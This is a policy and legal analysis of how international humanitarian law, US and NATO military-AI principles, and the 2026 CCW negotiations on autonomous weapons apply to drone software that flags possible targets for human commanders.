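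The duty to verify falls on planners and commanders, and a reviewer who only confirms that a picture shows a truck is usually neither. The duty still limits what a commander may do with the reviewer's report. It extends to what is "feasible", which generally means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. Suppose the picture is 30 minutes old, the attack is an hour away, and the drone is still overhead and can take a second look in five minutes without putting anyone at risk. The commander should normally ask for one. Much less may be feasible if the truck is approaching soldiers under fire and the drone has lost its link.

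Equipment choices can rule out checks that would otherwise have been easy. If the drone erases its unflagged video, a planner cannot go back to see whether children climbed into the truck before the flag. The duty mainly concerns what planners can do with the means they have, so it is hard to read it as a general order to keep every recording. Still, a force that gives up an easy check in advance has a weak case for later calling it impossible.

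Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians in military operations. The term "military operations" is broader than "attack" and can reasonably cover a reconnaissance flight that supports combat. The article sets no minimum recall or precision for the detector.

#### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not define "means" or "method", so it is uncertain whether states must review decision-support software.

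The argument for reviewing software that ranks people or vehicles as a weapon is that it can determine which of them a commander considers attacking, even though it causes no physical harm itself. But binoculars, maps and weather forecasts also influence attacks, and lawyers can't review them all as weapons. A sensible test would be whether a force intends to rely on the software's output when it chooses targets. This would exclude a general-purpose camera but include a program that lists suggested targets. Many detectors would fall between the two, and states have not agreed on a test for them.

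The United States is not bound by article 36, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the Pentagon acquires or modifies autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A September 2026 memo on defences against drones, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. It exempts equipment that isn't a weapon, such as passive sensors, from extensive review. The exemption is reasonable for a microphone that warns of approaching drones, but the lack of a warhead is a poor guide to how much review a detector needs when its flags help to select people for attack.

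#### Principles for military AI

The general principles for military AI are not limited to weapons, so they clearly cover flagging software. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted the five principles that its advisory board had proposed the year before. One of them, "Reliable", requires AI to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout its life. This supports retesting a detector when its flags start going to targeting staff.

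NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists six similar principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The US State Department issued a political declaration on military AI in November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service. None of these documents creates new obligations under international law. Directive 3000.09 makes the Pentagon's principles part of a formal directive, but only for AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

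The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how the Pentagon follows a related set of six tenets from 2021. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the GAO official who led the review says the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. The GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets or process surveillance. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

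Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But uncertainty about monitoring is worrying for alert-driven review, because reviewers cannot notice a rise in misses themselves. The Pentagon's responsible AI division also had few staff to help, with three of ten authorised posts filled as of February 2026.

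### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

International negotiations have also concentrated on weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on a set of rules. The Express Tribune (2026) reported agreement on the text in early September.

The text describes lethal autonomous weapon systems and affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The text also restricts systems that cannot comply with that law. Turkey's delegate stated for the record that the references to control and judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control, according to an automatic transcript published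 by the United Nations.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes further requirements in an earlier draft, covering predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability and tests in realistic and varied conditions. IANS reports that US and Russian diplomats spent almost 15 hours revising the text on the final day. They removed the requirements for predictable and reliable operation and a provision for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. References to explainability and traceability were also removed.

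The deleted provision on human review is the most relevant deletion for reconnaissance. Since the text concerned autonomous weapons, the provision might not have applied to a separate drone that sends flags to an analyst. But it dealt directly with the step between a machine's identification and an attack, and it could have become a model for rules on decision-support software.

#### Two more years of work

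At the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, according to A News. The experts will also recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and stressed that a binding treaty remained possible.

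Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Under the consensus rule, one objection was enough to block it.

Published counts of support differ because they measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. The Red Cross cited 163 states after the November conference, but those states supported a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument", which could be non-binding.

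#### What the positions mean for a drone that only flags

The Red Cross seeks two limits that the draft lacked. One would ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. To illustrate the second limit, the Red Cross describes a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before a weapon strikes it.

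A drone could have the same problem if it flagged the bus while the soldiers were aboard and a commander acted on the flag an hour later. The proposed limits would not apply to that drone, because a person would choose the target, but they would apply if someone connected the detector directly to a weapon that attacked whatever it flagged.

| Position | What it seeks for autonomous weapons | Effect on a drone that only flags |
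|---|---|---|
| Red Cross | A binding ban on unpredictable weapons and those that target people, with limits on the rest | No direct limit, even on flagging people, unless flags trigger attacks without a person choosing the target |
| States seeking a treaty | Early negotiations on binding prohibitions and restrictions | None directly, unless negotiators also include rules for AI that identifies targets |
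| United States and Russia | No commitment to a binding treaty, and fewer detailed requirements than the draft had | Existing law and national policies continue to apply |

The United States does not support a ban. In a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that automated identification and tracking can help weapons strike military objectives more accurately, with less harm to civilians. This is plausible for a clearly recognisable tank, but much less so for a person whose status depends on their role or conduct.

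Russia has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. For drones that only flag possible targets, this means relying on article 57, which gives commanders a serious duty but sets no test for the software. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons wouldn't set one either. To close this gap, negotiators would have to extend the rules to software that nominates targets for people to approve. The provision on human review, deleted in September, would be a good place to start.
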